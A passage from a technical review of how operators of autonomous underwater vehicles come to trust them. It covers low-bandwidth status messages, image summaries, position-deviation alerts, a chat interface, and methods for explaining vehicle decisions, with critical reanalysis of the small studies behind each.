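Smith argues that aviators need better technology before they will trust drones, but that they also need training, mission experience and technical understanding. He expects the way the navy organises its squadrons to determine how quickly they get these. Exposure alone isn't enough, since by his account aviators still did not trust drones after sharing the sky with them for nearly a decade. Much of that experience was keeping out of the drones' way, which teaches people little about how well a drone does its job.

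In *You can't just add autonomy*, Gladman, a naval architect writing about crewed submarines, puts more weight on design. He argues that trust comes from systems that make their intentions clear, behave consistently and communicate their confidence and limitations. He objects to designing a system first and then asking operators to adapt to it.

Both are opinion pieces, and neither is about AUVs. No study seems to have compared more experienced operators to operators with a better interface. For AUVs, the case for experience is strongest when a vehicle is new, because its users will do things its designers did not expect. Sailors found the navigation errors at anchor by using the vehicle, and engineers could then improve the design. A clearer display would not have prevented those errors.

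Operators learn little from experience about rare faults or about decisions whose results they never see. Even after twenty years at sea, an operator won't have learned to recognise a fault that occurs once in 1,000 dives, but might learn to in an afternoon of simulator training. Operators also learn little from a dive if they can't find out why the vehicle changed course. Fleet experience deserves priority while a team is discovering what a vehicle can do, but the interface still needs attention.

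### Whether training improves calibration

The best evidence on training is about performance. Carnegie Mellon University adapted a course for robot technicians for the navy's new specialists and piloted it in summer 2024. The university reports that the first participants valued working with several robots, learning how all the parts of a system fit together, and the lessons on programming and AI. People had argued about including those lessons because the job involves neither writing code nor training AI models.

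Sailors who completed the training took part in a field competition. In one task, they had a few hours to learn to use an unfamiliar ground vehicle, steer it through a tented area and identify objects from the data. In another, they trained an image-recognition model to help them find an object in long video recordings. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Prepares Navy Robotics Specialists for the Age of AI* reports that the trained sailors did significantly better than a comparison group.

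This is encouraging, and understanding the whole system better should help operators judge what a fault means. But a sailor can become much better at using a robot without becoming better at judging when it will fail. The robot in the first task was also on land, where its users could quickly see the results of their decisions.

No published study seems to have measured AUV operators' trust before and after training and compared it with the vehicle's reliability. Thieme and Utne estimated the benefit of training from their model, not from data on trainees. Researchers could get better evidence fairly cheaply by giving trained and untrained operators two simulated vehicles, one of which fails much more often, and seeing which group learns to interrupt the worse vehicle more and the better one less.

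## Keeping operators informed during a mission

After an AUV dives, operators can judge it only by what they receive over the acoustic link. They may get a few dozen bytes every few minutes, and from these they must decide whether to leave the vehicle alone, change its task or bring it to the surface. Engineers have found good ways to fit useful information into such small messages, and software at the surface can fill some of the gaps between them. Evidence that these methods improve operators' trust or understanding comes mainly from a few small studies by one group in Edinburgh.

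### Choosing what to send

A message is worth sending if it could change what somebody does next. A supervisor deciding whether to recall a vehicle needs the battery level more than the water temperature, while a scientist may need the temperature more. In *Talking Autonomous Vehicles*, Hastie, Liu and colleagues studied these needs while building REGIME, a system that turns AUV data into written reports. They showed videos to people in different jobs, asked what information each would want, and interviewed potential users. Operations managers wanted a brief account of everything. Maintenance crews wanted to know only what had gone wrong and what would help with training. Scientists wanted to know only whether the vehicle was collecting valid data.

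An acoustic link can't carry a separate report for each operator, but the vehicle can send one compact message and software at the surface can select what each operator sees. REGIME has a settings panel for this.

The vehicle doesn't need to send words either, because software on the ship can write a sentence around a number. "The battery is at 62 per cent" takes 29 bytes as text, one more than the entire status message from Durrant and colleagues' small AUVs. The number alone takes 7 bits. The two unused bytes in their message could hold a battery percentage, one of 32 fault codes and one of 16 task numbers.

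Urgent messages are worth repeating. If the link loses 30 per cent of messages at random, sending a fault warning three times instead of once cuts the chance that it never arrives from 30 per cent to less than 3 per cent. The vehicle should leave a few minutes between repeats, because losses tend to come in bursts.

Information from an underwater vehicle is soon out of date. A vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second may be 180 metres from its reported position after two minutes. A chart that shows only the last reported position, without its age, encourages the operator to trust that position too much. A circle that grows around the position until the next message would show how far the vehicle may have moved.

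The information on a display seems to affect trust. *Why did the Robot do That?* reports on uncrewed boats whose control screen also showed previous locations, points of interest and navigational information. Users said they trusted the system more and were more confident of completing the mission. Greater trust is an improvement only if they had trusted the system too little before.

### A few pictures to stand for thousands

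An AUV that takes a photograph every 3 seconds will take about 2,800 on a mission of 2 hours 20 minutes. If each compressed image takes 15 minutes to send, operators can see about nine before the vehicle returns. *Visual Summaries for Low-Bandwidth Semantic Mapping with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Kaeli, Leonard and Singh, 2014) proposes a way for the vehicle to choose which images to send.

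The software picks 1,000 points in each photograph, assigns each point to one of 14 visual patterns and counts how often each pattern occurs. It then measures how different two photographs are with a formula from information theory:

d(p, q) = ½ Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)] + ½ Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)]

Here p(x) and q(x) are the shares of pattern *x* in the two photographs. Suppose there were only two patterns, smooth and rough. A photograph of sand that is 90 per cent smooth would differ by about 0.01 from another that is 85 per cent smooth, and by 0.91 from a photograph of boulders that is 30 per cent smooth.

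The vehicle keeps a small set of photographs that summarise the dive so far. The "surprise" of a new photograph is its difference from the most similar one in the set. If the surprise is high enough, the software adds the photograph to the set and merges two similar groups to make room.

Deciding which of these photographs to send is harder. The most surprising one may be an outlier, such as a close-up of a passing fish, while the one that represents the most others may look almost the same as a picture the ship already has. The software looks for a photograph that differs from those already sent but still represents a reasonable number of others. The vehicle keeps each picture it sends in the set for the rest of the dive, because sending a replacement would take another 15 minutes.

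For each remaining photograph, the vehicle needs to send only where it was taken and a label for the transmitted photograph it most resembles. With up to 16 groups, each label takes 4 bits, so labels for the 300 photographs taken in 15 minutes total 150 bytes before compression. Software on the ship can use the labels to colour a map of the seabed.

Kaeli and colleagues simulated sending pictures over the slow link, using 2,800 photographs that an AUV called SeaBED had taken in the Stellwagen Bank sanctuary, off Massachusetts, in 2003. The first picture was ready after 147 photographs, about seven minutes into the dive, and eight more followed at 15-minute intervals. Each picture represented a group of photographs, and the researchers then merged the nine groups into five: sand, mud, rubble, piled boulders, and lone boulders in sand. The piled boulders matched the tops of ridges on a depth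 map. With a map of these seabed types during the dive, an operator could send the vehicle back to the boulders for a closer look, or end a survey that was photographing the wrong kind of seabed.

The same pictures would show whether the camera and strobe were working, which the small AUVs' status messages could not. That alone could prevent some of the overtrust that operators develop when a vehicle returns on time.

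The coloured map is weaker evidence than the pictures. Each colour depends on one photograph that the operator has seen and hundreds of others that the software has classed as similar. If a fifth of the photographs labelled "mud" show something else, an operator who requests one of them at random has a 20 per cent chance of discovering the problem. Requesting three raises the chance to 49 per cent but occupies the link for 45 minutes. The loop of meaning and trust that Kaeli describes could raise operators' trust even where the labels are wrong.

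Kaeli also describes software that looks for objects it wasn't trained to recognise. It finds patches of a sonar image that stand out from their surroundings, groups similar patches and keeps the groups that are rare across the whole survey. On sonar data from the search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the software picked out both the wreckage and many geological formations, so a person would still have to tell them apart.

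The vehicle could send the unusual patches to the operator, who would decide which to inspect more closely, or it could inspect a set number of them on every survey line without asking. Kaeli argues that the set number improves trust by keeping the mission simple and easy to track. It also helps the operator spot trouble. If the vehicle may make three 10-minute inspections per line, they can delay it by up to 30 minutes by the end of the first line, so a 50-minute delay needs another explanation.

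### Relays and undersea networks

A relay at the surface lets people follow an AUV from much further away. It receives the vehicle's messages by sound and passes them on by radio. The relay was a robot boat in Robb and colleagues' trials in the Scottish loch, but a moored buoy would also work.

Getting the software to work with a real AUV took six days of trials over about six weeks. The developers had tested it on simulated AUVs that were always within reach of Wi-Fi, so it was not ready for a vehicle with an intermittent acoustic link. The real vehicle also formatted its messages differently. The mission plan and objectives came through correctly, but the vehicle's location did not. Such problems are normal when software is first used on a real vehicle, but an operator who didn't know about them could easily have blamed the AUV.

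Relays help most when several can receive the vehicle's messages directly. If two relays each miss 30 per cent of messages independently, both will miss the same message only 9 per cent of the time. Sending messages through a chain of relays makes losses more likely. If each of two acoustic hops loses 30 per cent of messages, only 49 per cent arrive unless the system resends lost ones.

A relay failure can also stop the AUV's messages from reaching the ship. When an operator hears nothing from the AUV, the vehicle may be working normally and sending messages to a relay boat with a flat battery. The relay should therefore send regular reports of its own, and the display should show separately when the ship last heard from the relay and from the AUV.

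An AUV can also relay information from another AUV to the operator. Abdullah and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an operator asks a lead vehicle how many survey legs a second vehicle has completed, and the lead vehicle gets the answer from the second.

Navies have wanted to join such links into networks for decades. *Forward…from the Seaweb* (Strachan, 2026) traces the US Navy's efforts to Seaweb, a project from the 1990s that connected seabed sensors, submarines and UUVs through acoustic modems, relays and surface gateways. Its engineers ran about fifty experiments at sea, in water up to 300 metres deep and under Arctic ice. The system could support operations over areas of 100 to 10,000 square kilometres.

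In February 2026, a US Navy research centre asked companies to propose a successor, called Networked Expeditionary Routing and Exchange for Undersea Systems (NEREUS). It would use existing acoustic modems and add software to route messages among UUVs, sensors and other nodes. Strachan wrote in December 2026 that it was unclear what became of the request.

If the navy builds NEREUS, its operators should expect to communicate with vehicles farther away, but not in more detail, because the modems and their physical limits would be the same. A supervisor might be able to ask a vehicle 50 kilometres away for its battery level, but a photograph would still be slow to send, and slower if each relay had to receive and resend it.

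### Predicting what the vehicle does between messages

Software can also make better use of the messages that do arrive. In 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence and Security Accelerator chose SeeByte to develop a proof of concept that would adjust the number and content of messages to the operator, predict the vehicle's actions between updates, and point out any difference between its predictions and the vehicle's actual behaviour. SeeByte's announcement includes no test results or method, but a standard statistical test is one way the comparison could work.

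Software at the surface has the mission plan, the vehicle's usual speed and its last reported position, so it can work out where the vehicle should be when the next message arrives. The reported position will never match exactly. To decide whether the difference matters, the software divides it by the error it would normally expect:

d² = (Δx/σ)² + (Δy/σ)²

Δx and Δy are the eastward and northward differences between the reported and predicted positions. σ is the standard deviation of the difference along each axis, and it has to include errors in both the prediction and the report. If those errors have standard deviations of 32 and 24 metres, σ is 40 metres, because 32² + 24² = 40².

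If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the squared normalised error, d², will exceed 5.99 only 5 per cent of the time when the vehicle is on course. Suppose σ is 40 metres and a message puts the vehicle 120 metres east of its predicted position. Then d² is (120/40)² = 9, which is above the limit of 5.99, so the software raises an alert. It would not do so at 60 metres east, where d² is 2.25. With this σ, the limit corresponds to a distance of 98 metres in any direction.

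The result is reliable only if σ is realistic. If the true σ is 60 metres and the software assumes 40, it will flag 26 per cent of messages from a vehicle that is on course. If the true σ is 40 metres and the software assumes 80, the 120-metre departure scores only 2.25 and is not flagged. σ also has to grow with the time since the last message, because an unmeasured current has had longer to push the vehicle away from the forecast.

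The test also depends on whose position estimate the software uses. A vehicle whose navigation has drifted may report that it is exactly on course, so a test based on its reports can catch a changed plan or a jammed fin but not the drift. To detect drift, the ship has to track the vehicle by sound and compare its own measurement with the forecast.

Onboard replanning complicates the forecast, since a vehicle that reorients its survey lines to suit the current will soon be far from the rehearsal track. If the vehicle sends a short code for the change, the surface software can start a new forecast from the revised plan. This makes the alert more useful, because it picks out departures that no reported change explains.

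A designer could save more bandwidth by running the same prediction on the vehicle and having the vehicle report only when it departs from the forecast. But the operator could not then tell whether silence meant that everything was going to plan or that the link had failed, so the vehicle would still need to send a short regular message.

### How many false alarms to accept

A 5 per cent error rate applies to every message. If a vehicle sends a message every 10 minutes on a 12-hour dive and 30 per cent are lost, about 50 arrive, so operators will receive two or three false alerts even if the vehicle never leaves its course.

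Designers can raise the limit, but then more real departures will go undetected. The table compares two limits, with σ at 40 metres. The last column assumes that 1 per cent of messages come from a vehicle that is 120 metres off course and the rest from one that is on course.

| Limit on d² | Distance that raises an alert | False alerts in 50 messages from a vehicle on course | Chance that one message reveals a 120-metre departure | Share of alerts that are real |
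|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.99 | 98 metres | 2.5 | 77% | 13% |
| 13.8 | 149 metres | 0.05 | 29% | 74% |

With the lower limit, an operator who learns that six in seven alerts are false alarms may start to ignore them all, as sonar operators did with the mine-detection software. With the higher limit, the operator has good reason to take an alert seriously, but the absence of an alert is poor evidence that the vehicle is on course.

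A display can use both limits if it treats them differently. Crossing the lower one might turn the vehicle's symbol yellow and trigger a request for an extra status message, which takes a few seconds of acoustic transmission. Only crossing the higher one would interrupt the supervisor. Near an exclusion zone, where 120 metres matters more, the team could set both limits lower and accept the extra alerts.

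Waiting for two alerts in a row also reduces false alarms. If errors were independent, two false alerts in a row would occur in one of every 400 pairs of messages. The actual rate is higher, because a current that pushes the vehicle east of its forecast position at 10:00 is probably still pushing it east at 10:10.

### A chat window beside the map

Maps show a vehicle's position well but are less suited to showing, for example, when a survey will finish. Heriot-Watt University and SeeByte developed MIRIAM, a chat interface that appears beside SeeTrack's map and status table. In *MIRIAM* (2017), Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues say operators can ask about a vehicle's status, plan, past activities, progress and faults, and about when it will arrive somewhere or finish a task. The software can interpret a question in the context of earlier ones, so an operator who has asked where one survey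 area is can then ask "What about Survey1?"

MIRIAM also sends messages without waiting for a question. It warns of faults, a low battery or a change of objectives, and it pins critical warnings so they stay in view while the conversation scrolls. Operators can ask it to remind them of something later, such as having the battery checked.

The version of MIRIAM that Robb and colleagues tested used fixed rules. It identified the operator's question, looked up the answer in a database of mission data and put it into a ready-made sentence. They say this suited their funders, who wanted standard expressions that fitted operating procedures. It also keeps the software from making up a battery level, though the software can misinterpret the question. By 2020, according to *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020), people could speak to MIRIAM as well as type,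 and it also worked with drones and ground vehicles. Some versions can explain a vehicle's behaviour.

Chat could create a new kind of overtrust. MIRIAM answers from a database at the surface, so it can reply at once even if the vehicle has been silent for an hour. An operator who gets a fluent, instant reply about the vehicle's position may feel in touch with the vehicle, even though the reply is based on an old message. Designers can reduce this risk by including the time of the data in every answer, such as "62 per cent at 15:40, no contact since".

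In the loch trials, operators could use MIRIAM only to ask questions and had to start or abort the mission through SeeTrack. This was inconvenient, but it meant that no dive could end because of a misunderstood sentence.

### Words alone, or words with a map

Hastie and colleagues tested REGIME, MIRIAM's predecessor, on 15 software engineers and operators who worked with AUVs. One group saw only written updates from a mission, while the other saw the same kind of updates with a map of the vehicle's path and estimated position. Everyone then rated statements about trust and understanding from 1 to 5.

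Both groups most often gave a 4 when rating their trust that the AUV was doing what it should. For understanding what the vehicle was doing, the most common rating was 5 with the map and 4 without. Hastie and colleagues conclude that operators need both words and pictures, but say they had too few participants for a statistical analysis. With seven or eight people in each group, one or two changed answers could shift the most common rating.

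Hastie and colleagues write of a more accurate mental model, but they asked people to rate how well they understood the mission and did not test whether they knew what had happened in it. A larger sample would not fix this, because someone can feel sure of a wrong explanation. The experiment also assumed that communications were working, so nobody had to interpret a gap in the reports.

Later that year, Hastie, Liu and Patron (2017), in *Trust Triggers for Multimodal Command and Control Interfaces*, made the same comparison and looked at events that might change trust during a mission. Several, such as anomalous sensor readings, noticeably changed participants' trust in the vehicle, and the researchers judged the changes appropriate. This is some of the most relevant evidence on AUV operators, because they can calibrate their trust during a mission only if it can change.

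An operator's trust can change in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Suppose a strange depth reading raises the chance of a failed mission from 5 to 15 per cent. An operator who now puts it at 50 per cent is right to be more worried, but may abort a dive that is still very likely to succeed. The reading should also affect trust in some functions more than others. It is a reason to doubt the depth record, and perhaps the vehicle's ability to keep clear of the seabed, but not its camera.

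The study also found that people's trust was related to how clear their mental model was, and that this model was clearer with the map. Clarity may increase trust, but people who already trust a vehicle may also be quicker to feel that they understand it.

### Whether chat improves situation awareness

Robb and colleagues measured what people knew about a mission instead of asking how well they thought they understood it. The 16 participants all worked for SeeTrack's maker and had helped to develop the display. They watched a recording of a simulated single-AUV mission in SeeTrack, with MIRIAM running beside it. The researchers ran the mission at eight times normal speed to save time and make the task harder.

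The experimenters paused the mission at eight set points and asked one question aloud each time. The questions covered Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. One was "What is the total mission progress?", and another was whether the battery would last to the recovery point. Participants could find the answers in the chat, SeeTrack or both. An answer of "don't know" counted as wrong.

Participants answered 85.2 per cent of the questions correctly on average, or nearly seven out of eight, and individual scores ranged from 62.5 to 100 per cent. The typical participant used the chat for six answers and SeeTrack for four, with some answers drawing on both. The greater use of the chat surprised the researchers, since the participants knew SeeTrack well and had never used the chat before.

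People who used the chat more also tended to score higher. The researchers had also measured how strongly each person preferred to think in diagrams and spatial relations, and people with a stronger preference used the chat less and scored lower. After adjusting for this preference, the partial correlation with accuracy was 0.72 for chat use and −0.58 for SeeTrack use. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 16 people, and the true value for chat use could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

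Robb and colleagues describe this as evidence that adding chat can improve situation awareness over graphics alone. Their study can't show that, because it had no control group that did the task with graphics alone. More attentive participants may have used the chat more and would have scored well anyway. Participants may also have turned to SeeTrack mainly for the questions they found difficult, which would make SeeTrack look worse than it is.

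The task favoured the chat because people who were asked aloud how far the mission had progressed could type the same question into the chat window. The scores are good evidence that people can look up facts quickly in MIRIAM, but weaker evidence of whether an operator would notice an unexpected problem that nobody had asked about.

MIRIAM answered most questions suitably, but not reliably enough to be an operator's only source of information. Its success rate was 78.8 per cent across all questions, and 86.4 per cent excluding misspelled questions and those outside its subject. One participant complained that it was hard to rephrase a question once they had it in mind. Another liked using the chat to confirm what SeeTrack showed and thought this would make operators more comfortable and assertive in their decisions. That comfort is only partly justified, because both displays use the same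 vehicle data, so if the vehicle reports the wrong position, the map and the chat will both be wrong.

Five participants liked the unprompted messages, particularly the fault warnings and task-completion notices, but two thought there was sometimes too much information. One of these two praised the fault alerts but found some too wordy and some status updates too frequent, and suspected that the speed of the simulation was the cause. At eight times normal speed, updates that would arrive four minutes apart at sea came every 30 seconds. Robb and colleagues mention that chat has overloaded people in military training exercises, so overload is a real risk when several vehicles and people share a channel. On an ordinary dive with one AUV, though, the supervisor is more likely to spend hours with very little to read, and the sped-up mission could not show how well people would follow events under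 those conditions.

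## Explaining what the vehicle does and why

MIRIAM, the chat interface described above, can look up a battery level or an arrival time in its database. Explaining a manoeuvre is harder, because the vehicle may never have sent the reason for it. Yet explanations of particular decisions were one of the five things potential MUM operators wanted from the vehicle.

An operator may ask why the vehicle is spiralling up. A torpedo-shaped AUV can steer only while moving forward, so it may climb in a spiral to stay near the same spot. It could be surfacing for a satellite fix, rising to the depth where it travels between tasks, or aborting the mission because of a leak. All three can look the same on a chart, but the first two are routine and the third may require a rescue.

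Researchers at Heriot-Watt University and SeeByte have tried three ways of explaining what a vehicle does and why. One uses an expert's spoken commentary, another a simpler model that imitates the vehicle's choices, and the third a language model that turns mission data into text. All three infer a likely reason from the available data, but it may not be the actual one.

### An expert's commentary

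Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explain Yourself*, asked an expert to watch videos of missions in SeeTrack and explain aloud what the vehicle was doing and why. They turned the commentary into a decision tree that links each manoeuvre to its possible causes. When an operator asks a question, the software compares the branches with the mission's status and history. It labels each possible reason as high confidence (above 80 per cent), medium (40 to 80 per cent) or low (below 40 per cent), and puts the results into ready-made sentences.

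In one example, an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling, and the software gives two possible reasons, both with medium confidence: to get a satellite fix, or to move to the travelling depth of 5 metres. When the operator asks again later, the software gives only the satellite fix, with high confidence. When asked why the vehicle needs a fix, it explains that a fix at the start of a survey improves the data. The software can also explain why something isn't happening, for instance that the vehicle may not take satellite fixes on its way to a particular point.

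This method doesn't require access to the vehicle's code, so it could also describe software that has learned from examples. The expert and the operators have similar backgrounds, which should make the explanations easy to follow. But the expert describes the vehicle from the outside and may misunderstand it or leave out a rare cause.

An omission could be misleading. Suppose 100 spiral ascents include 45 satellite fixes, 35 moves to the travelling depth and 20 aborts, but the expert never mentioned aborts. The tree would divide all the probability between the other two reasons, giving 56 per cent to a fix and 44 per cent to a change of depth. If a later message ruled out the change of depth, the tree would put the chance of a fix at 100 per cent. The true chance would be 69 per cent, because 20 of the 65 remaining ascents would be aborts.

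Missing data can cause the same mistake even if the tree includes aborts. If the software treats the absence of a leak alarm as proof that there is no leak, a single lost message can make it give a definite answer when the evidence is uncertain. Keeping an "unknown" branch would be safer.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues chose the confidence thresholds with the expert's help, but they don't report how often the high-confidence answers were right. A team could check the answers against the vehicle's logs after recovering it. If the labels are accurate, more than 40 of every 50 high-confidence answers should usually be correct.

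Some users said informally that phrases such as "it is likely" might reduce confidence in the system and be unsuitable in high-risk situations. That is a reason to word uncertainty carefully, perhaps with a number, but not to hide it. If operators become less confident because the evidence is weak, their trust is better calibrated than before.

### How many reasons to give

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, tested how much an explanation should contain. They recruited 21 AUV specialists, including operators and software engineers, and assigned seven to each of three versions of the chat. Everyone watched the same three videos of an AUV mission, with questions and answers beside the map. After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations had improved their understanding of how AUVs work and of what the vehicle was doing. They filled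 in a trust questionnaire at the end.

| Version | Answer about the spiral | Average rating of understanding | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several short reasons | A satellite fix, or a move to the travelling depth | 5.86 | 72% |
| Several detailed reasons | A satellite fix at the start of the survey to improve the data, or a move to the travelling depth of 5 metres | 5.31 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | A satellite fix at the start of the survey to improve the data | 5.00 | 68% |

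Chiyah Garcia and colleagues report that ratings of understanding were significantly higher for the version with several short reasons than for the other two. They suggest that specialists already knew the details and may have found them distracting. Before the experiment, the participants had rated their own understanding of AUVs at over 6 out of 7, so a novice might need the longer version.

The evidence is weaker than the published statistics suggest. Each person rated three videos, so a group of seven produced 21 ratings for each question. The analysis evidently treated these as if they came from 21 different people. It used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and measures how far the groups differ:

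H = [12 / (N(N + 1))] × Σ(Rᵢ² / nᵢ) − 3(N + 1)

N is the total number of scores, nᵢ is the number in group *i*, and Rᵢ is the sum of that group's ranks. With one score per person and no ties, H is largest when everyone in one group scores higher than everyone in the next. The rank sums are then 28, 77 and 126, and H is 17.82. The published value is higher, at 17.85, although the groups' scores clearly overlapped.

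Three ratings from one person contain less information than one rating from each of three people. If one person's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the 21 ratings are worth about 21/(1 + 2 × 0.5), or 10 to 11 independent ones. Short reasons would then be ahead of several detailed reasons by about 1.1 standard errors and ahead of one detailed reason by about 1.6, but a difference usually has to be about 2 standard errors to count as significant.

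The trust scores did not differ significantly even in the published analysis. With seven people per group, the true difference between the highest and lowest scores could plausibly be anything from 5 points in the opposite direction to 21 points in the observed direction. The experiment therefore can't show whether the wording affects trust. The ratings also measured how helpful people found the explanations, and nobody checked whether participants understood the vehicle correctly.

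Giving only one reason could be a problem when the most likely explanation changes, as it did in one video between the operator's first and second questions. People who had seen all the possible reasons had some warning of this, but to those who had seen only one, the system seemed inconsistent. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues think this may help explain why the single-reason group trusted the system less. However, that group's ratings for understanding how AUVs work rose over the three videos and ended higher than any other group's, so first impressions may change.

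There is a good case for listing several reasons, whatever the ratings show. If the most likely reason has a 55 per cent chance of being right, an operator who sees only that reason will get the wrong explanation 45 per cent of the time. A short list also reminds the operator to look for evidence for the others.

### A model that imitates the vehicle

An expert has to revise the commentary whenever engineers add or change a behaviour. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* proposes learning the decision tree from mission data instead. The software records the vehicle's state alongside its behaviour, then finds rules, known as a surrogate model, that predict the behaviour from the state.

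In this design, the data include the vehicle's battery level, location, velocity and objectives, and its possible behaviours include taking a satellite fix. When the vehicle starts to spiral, the software looks for the path through the tree that best matches the latest data. If that path leads to a satellite fix, the software gives the conditions along it as the explanation.

Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, trained a decision tree on 5,056 records from ten simulated missions. It used five inputs, such as the current objective and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle, to identify which of six behaviours the vehicle was performing, and was right about 90 per cent of the time. A neural network, which is much harder to interpret, was no more accurate. In a trial with two uncrewed boats on the Charles River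 in Boston, the decision tree was right for 99 per cent of 1,331 records.

This version could not have explained the spiral, because surfacing was not among its six behaviours. It would have had to classify data from a spiralling AUV as another behaviour on its list, such as normal travel to the next point, and explain that instead.

The 99 per cent figure also doesn't show how the errors were distributed. All of the roughly 13 mistakes in the Boston trial confused surveying with travelling. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the model lacked data marking the switch between them. Operators are most likely to ask for an explanation just after a switch. If 40 of the records came from those moments and contained all 13 errors, the model would have been right on only about 68 per cent of them.

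In one simulated mission, the vehicle had begun a survey, but its progress value did not reflect this, and the software generated a false explanation. An operator would have had no obvious way to tell that the explanation was false.

A correct prediction can come with the wrong reason. Gavriilidis and colleagues propose using Shapley values, a method from game theory, for models too complicated to read directly. The method estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging the changes each one causes.

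Take an invented model with two inputs that normally gives a satellite fix a 10 per cent chance. If it knows only that a survey is about to start, the chance rises to 40 per cent. If it knows only that the last fix was long ago, the chance rises to 30 per cent. With both facts, it rises to 90 per cent. The contributions, in percentage points, are:

Start of survey = ½[(40 − 10) + (90 − 30)] = 45

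Age of last fix = ½[(30 − 10) + (90 − 40)] = 35

Together they account for the full 80-point increase, so the explanation would give the start of the survey as the main reason. But these figures explain the imitation model's prediction, not the vehicle's decision. If the vehicle were rising because of a leak, and the model had no input for leaks, the method would still divide all 80 points between the survey and the old fix.

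Two ways of explaining the same prediction can also give different results. In the mission with the false explanation, the tree used three inputs, but the Shapley values attributed the prediction to only one of them, the current objective.

The 2022 design puts the explanation software ashore, where it has to rely on whatever data gets through the acoustic link. The boats in Boston stayed at the surface, so their trial did not show how well the method works with missing or outdated messages. Running the model on the vehicle would give it current data, and the vehicle could send the explanation as a short code. The explanation could still be wrong if the model lacked an important input.

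### Text from a language model

A language model can write its own sentences, which makes it more flexible than a system that uses ready-made ones. Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, trained three small language models to explain the behaviour of simulated boats and AUVs. The data for one AUV, Henry, recorded its depth, whether it was making a periodic ascent, and whether it had received a satellite update. If Henry was making an ascent and had no update yet, a good explanation would be that it was rising to get one.

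The researchers used an older language model, GPT-3.5, to write the training explanations, and the smaller models trained on them could have copied its mistakes as well as its style. The researchers checked whether the smaller models' explanations matched the vehicle's data. The best model, Mistral, scored about 98 per cent for "semantic accuracy" and 88 per cent for "semantic precision" when explaining why a vehicle did something.

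Precision is the share of references to places, states and decisions that match the data. Accuracy also counts every ordinary word as correct. A 40-word explanation with eight references, one of them wrong, would score 87.5 per cent for precision but 97.5 per cent for accuracy. The precision score is therefore more relevant to an operator, and it suggests roughly one unsupported detail per explanation.

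Neither score measures whether the explanation gives the right cause. "Henry is rising because it is heading north-east" would score perfectly if Henry was both rising and heading north-east.

Current language models are far more capable than the ones in this study and should make fewer such mistakes, but they still cannot interpret an alarm they don't receive. In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), writing from the perspective of NATO's maritime research centre in Italy, argue that language models should advise operators and help them interpret data, while conventional software continues to control the vehicle.

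They consider fault diagnosis the most promising use. During a mission, a sensor program might restart, the acoustic link might get worse, and the Doppler log might occasionally lose track of the seabed. Each problem may be manageable, but together they can make the navigation doubtful. A language model with access to the logs and alarms could put the events in order, rank the possible causes and summarise them for the operator.

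Celi and colleagues warn that invented details and poor reasoning about causes become more serious when the data are incomplete, arrive at different times and come from several systems. Suppose the spiralling vehicle's leak alarm went off at 14:02 and the vehicle began to rise at 14:03, but the clock on the alarm's computer was two minutes fast. The logs would place the leak at 14:04, after the ascent had begun. A language model that took those times literally could rule out the leak as the cause and write a convincing paragraph attributing the ascent to a satellite fix.

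They also suggest running a language model on the vehicle to help choose which information to send. This could make the leak alarm more likely to reach the ship, if the model identifies it as important. Their argument is based on experience at sea, and they report no trial. They propose judging such tools by how quickly operators diagnose faults, how hard they have to work, and how good their decisions are.

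Another way to reduce invention is to give the model a reliable source of facts. Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, connect several language models to an ontology, a structured collection of facts about a subject. The system checks whether a vehicle can do a mission, plans it and carries it out in simulation, and the operator can take part. An ontology could contain the rule that forbids satellite fixes on one part of the route, so the model would not have to guess it, but it could contain today's leak only if the vehicle reported it. The reported results compare the performance of different language models and do not show whether the system improves operators' trust.

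### Why, what if and why not

An operator may want to question the first answer. In a 2024 study, Gavriilidis and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation. A causal explanation gives the reason for what the vehicle is doing. A counterfactual explanation describes what would happen if something changed, for example if the operator cancelled the survey. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the vehicle is doing one thing instead of another, such as rising instead of continuing east.

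They tested these on 21 people from robotics companies and universities, 18 of whom were familiar or very familiar with autonomous vehicles. The participants watched recordings of simulated missions and answered questions with three options each, so someone who guessed would get about 33 per cent right.

| Subject of the question | Causal | Counterfactual | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's internal state | 68% | 56% | 36% |
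| Positions and surroundings | 47% | 77% | 78% |
| Reasons for decisions | 100% | 55% | 76% |
| All questions | 76% | 60% | 70% |

Causal explanations did best overall, but they appeared as captions, while participants had to select a question to get the other two kinds, so the comparison was not entirely fair. Gavriilidis and colleagues suggest that the captions may have left people too little time to take in details of position. If so, the difference has as much to do with how the explanations were presented as with their content.

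There were also few answers. The overall percentages fit about 63 answers for each kind of explanation, so causal explanations would have led to only four more correct answers than contrastive ones. The 47 per cent for causal explanations of positions fits 7 correct answers out of 15.

Participants did much better than chance, and Gavriilidis and colleagues conclude from this that the explanations helped. But participants could also learn from the video, and no group watched it without explanations. Such a group might well have beaten chance too, so we can't tell from the study how much the explanations added.

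In a second test, participants chose between expert-written templates and text from a language model, without knowing which was which. They preferred a template in 70 per cent of cases and the language model in 15 per cent. In most of the remaining cases they liked both equally. Each choice offered two templates but only one text from the model, so picking at random would select a template 67 per cent of the time. When participants preferred one kind over the other, they chose a template 82 per cent of the time, so the preference was probably real but weaker than it looks.

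For an AUV team, templates are a sensible default for answering common questions. A language model could handle unusual follow-up questions, as long as it also shows the data behind its answer.

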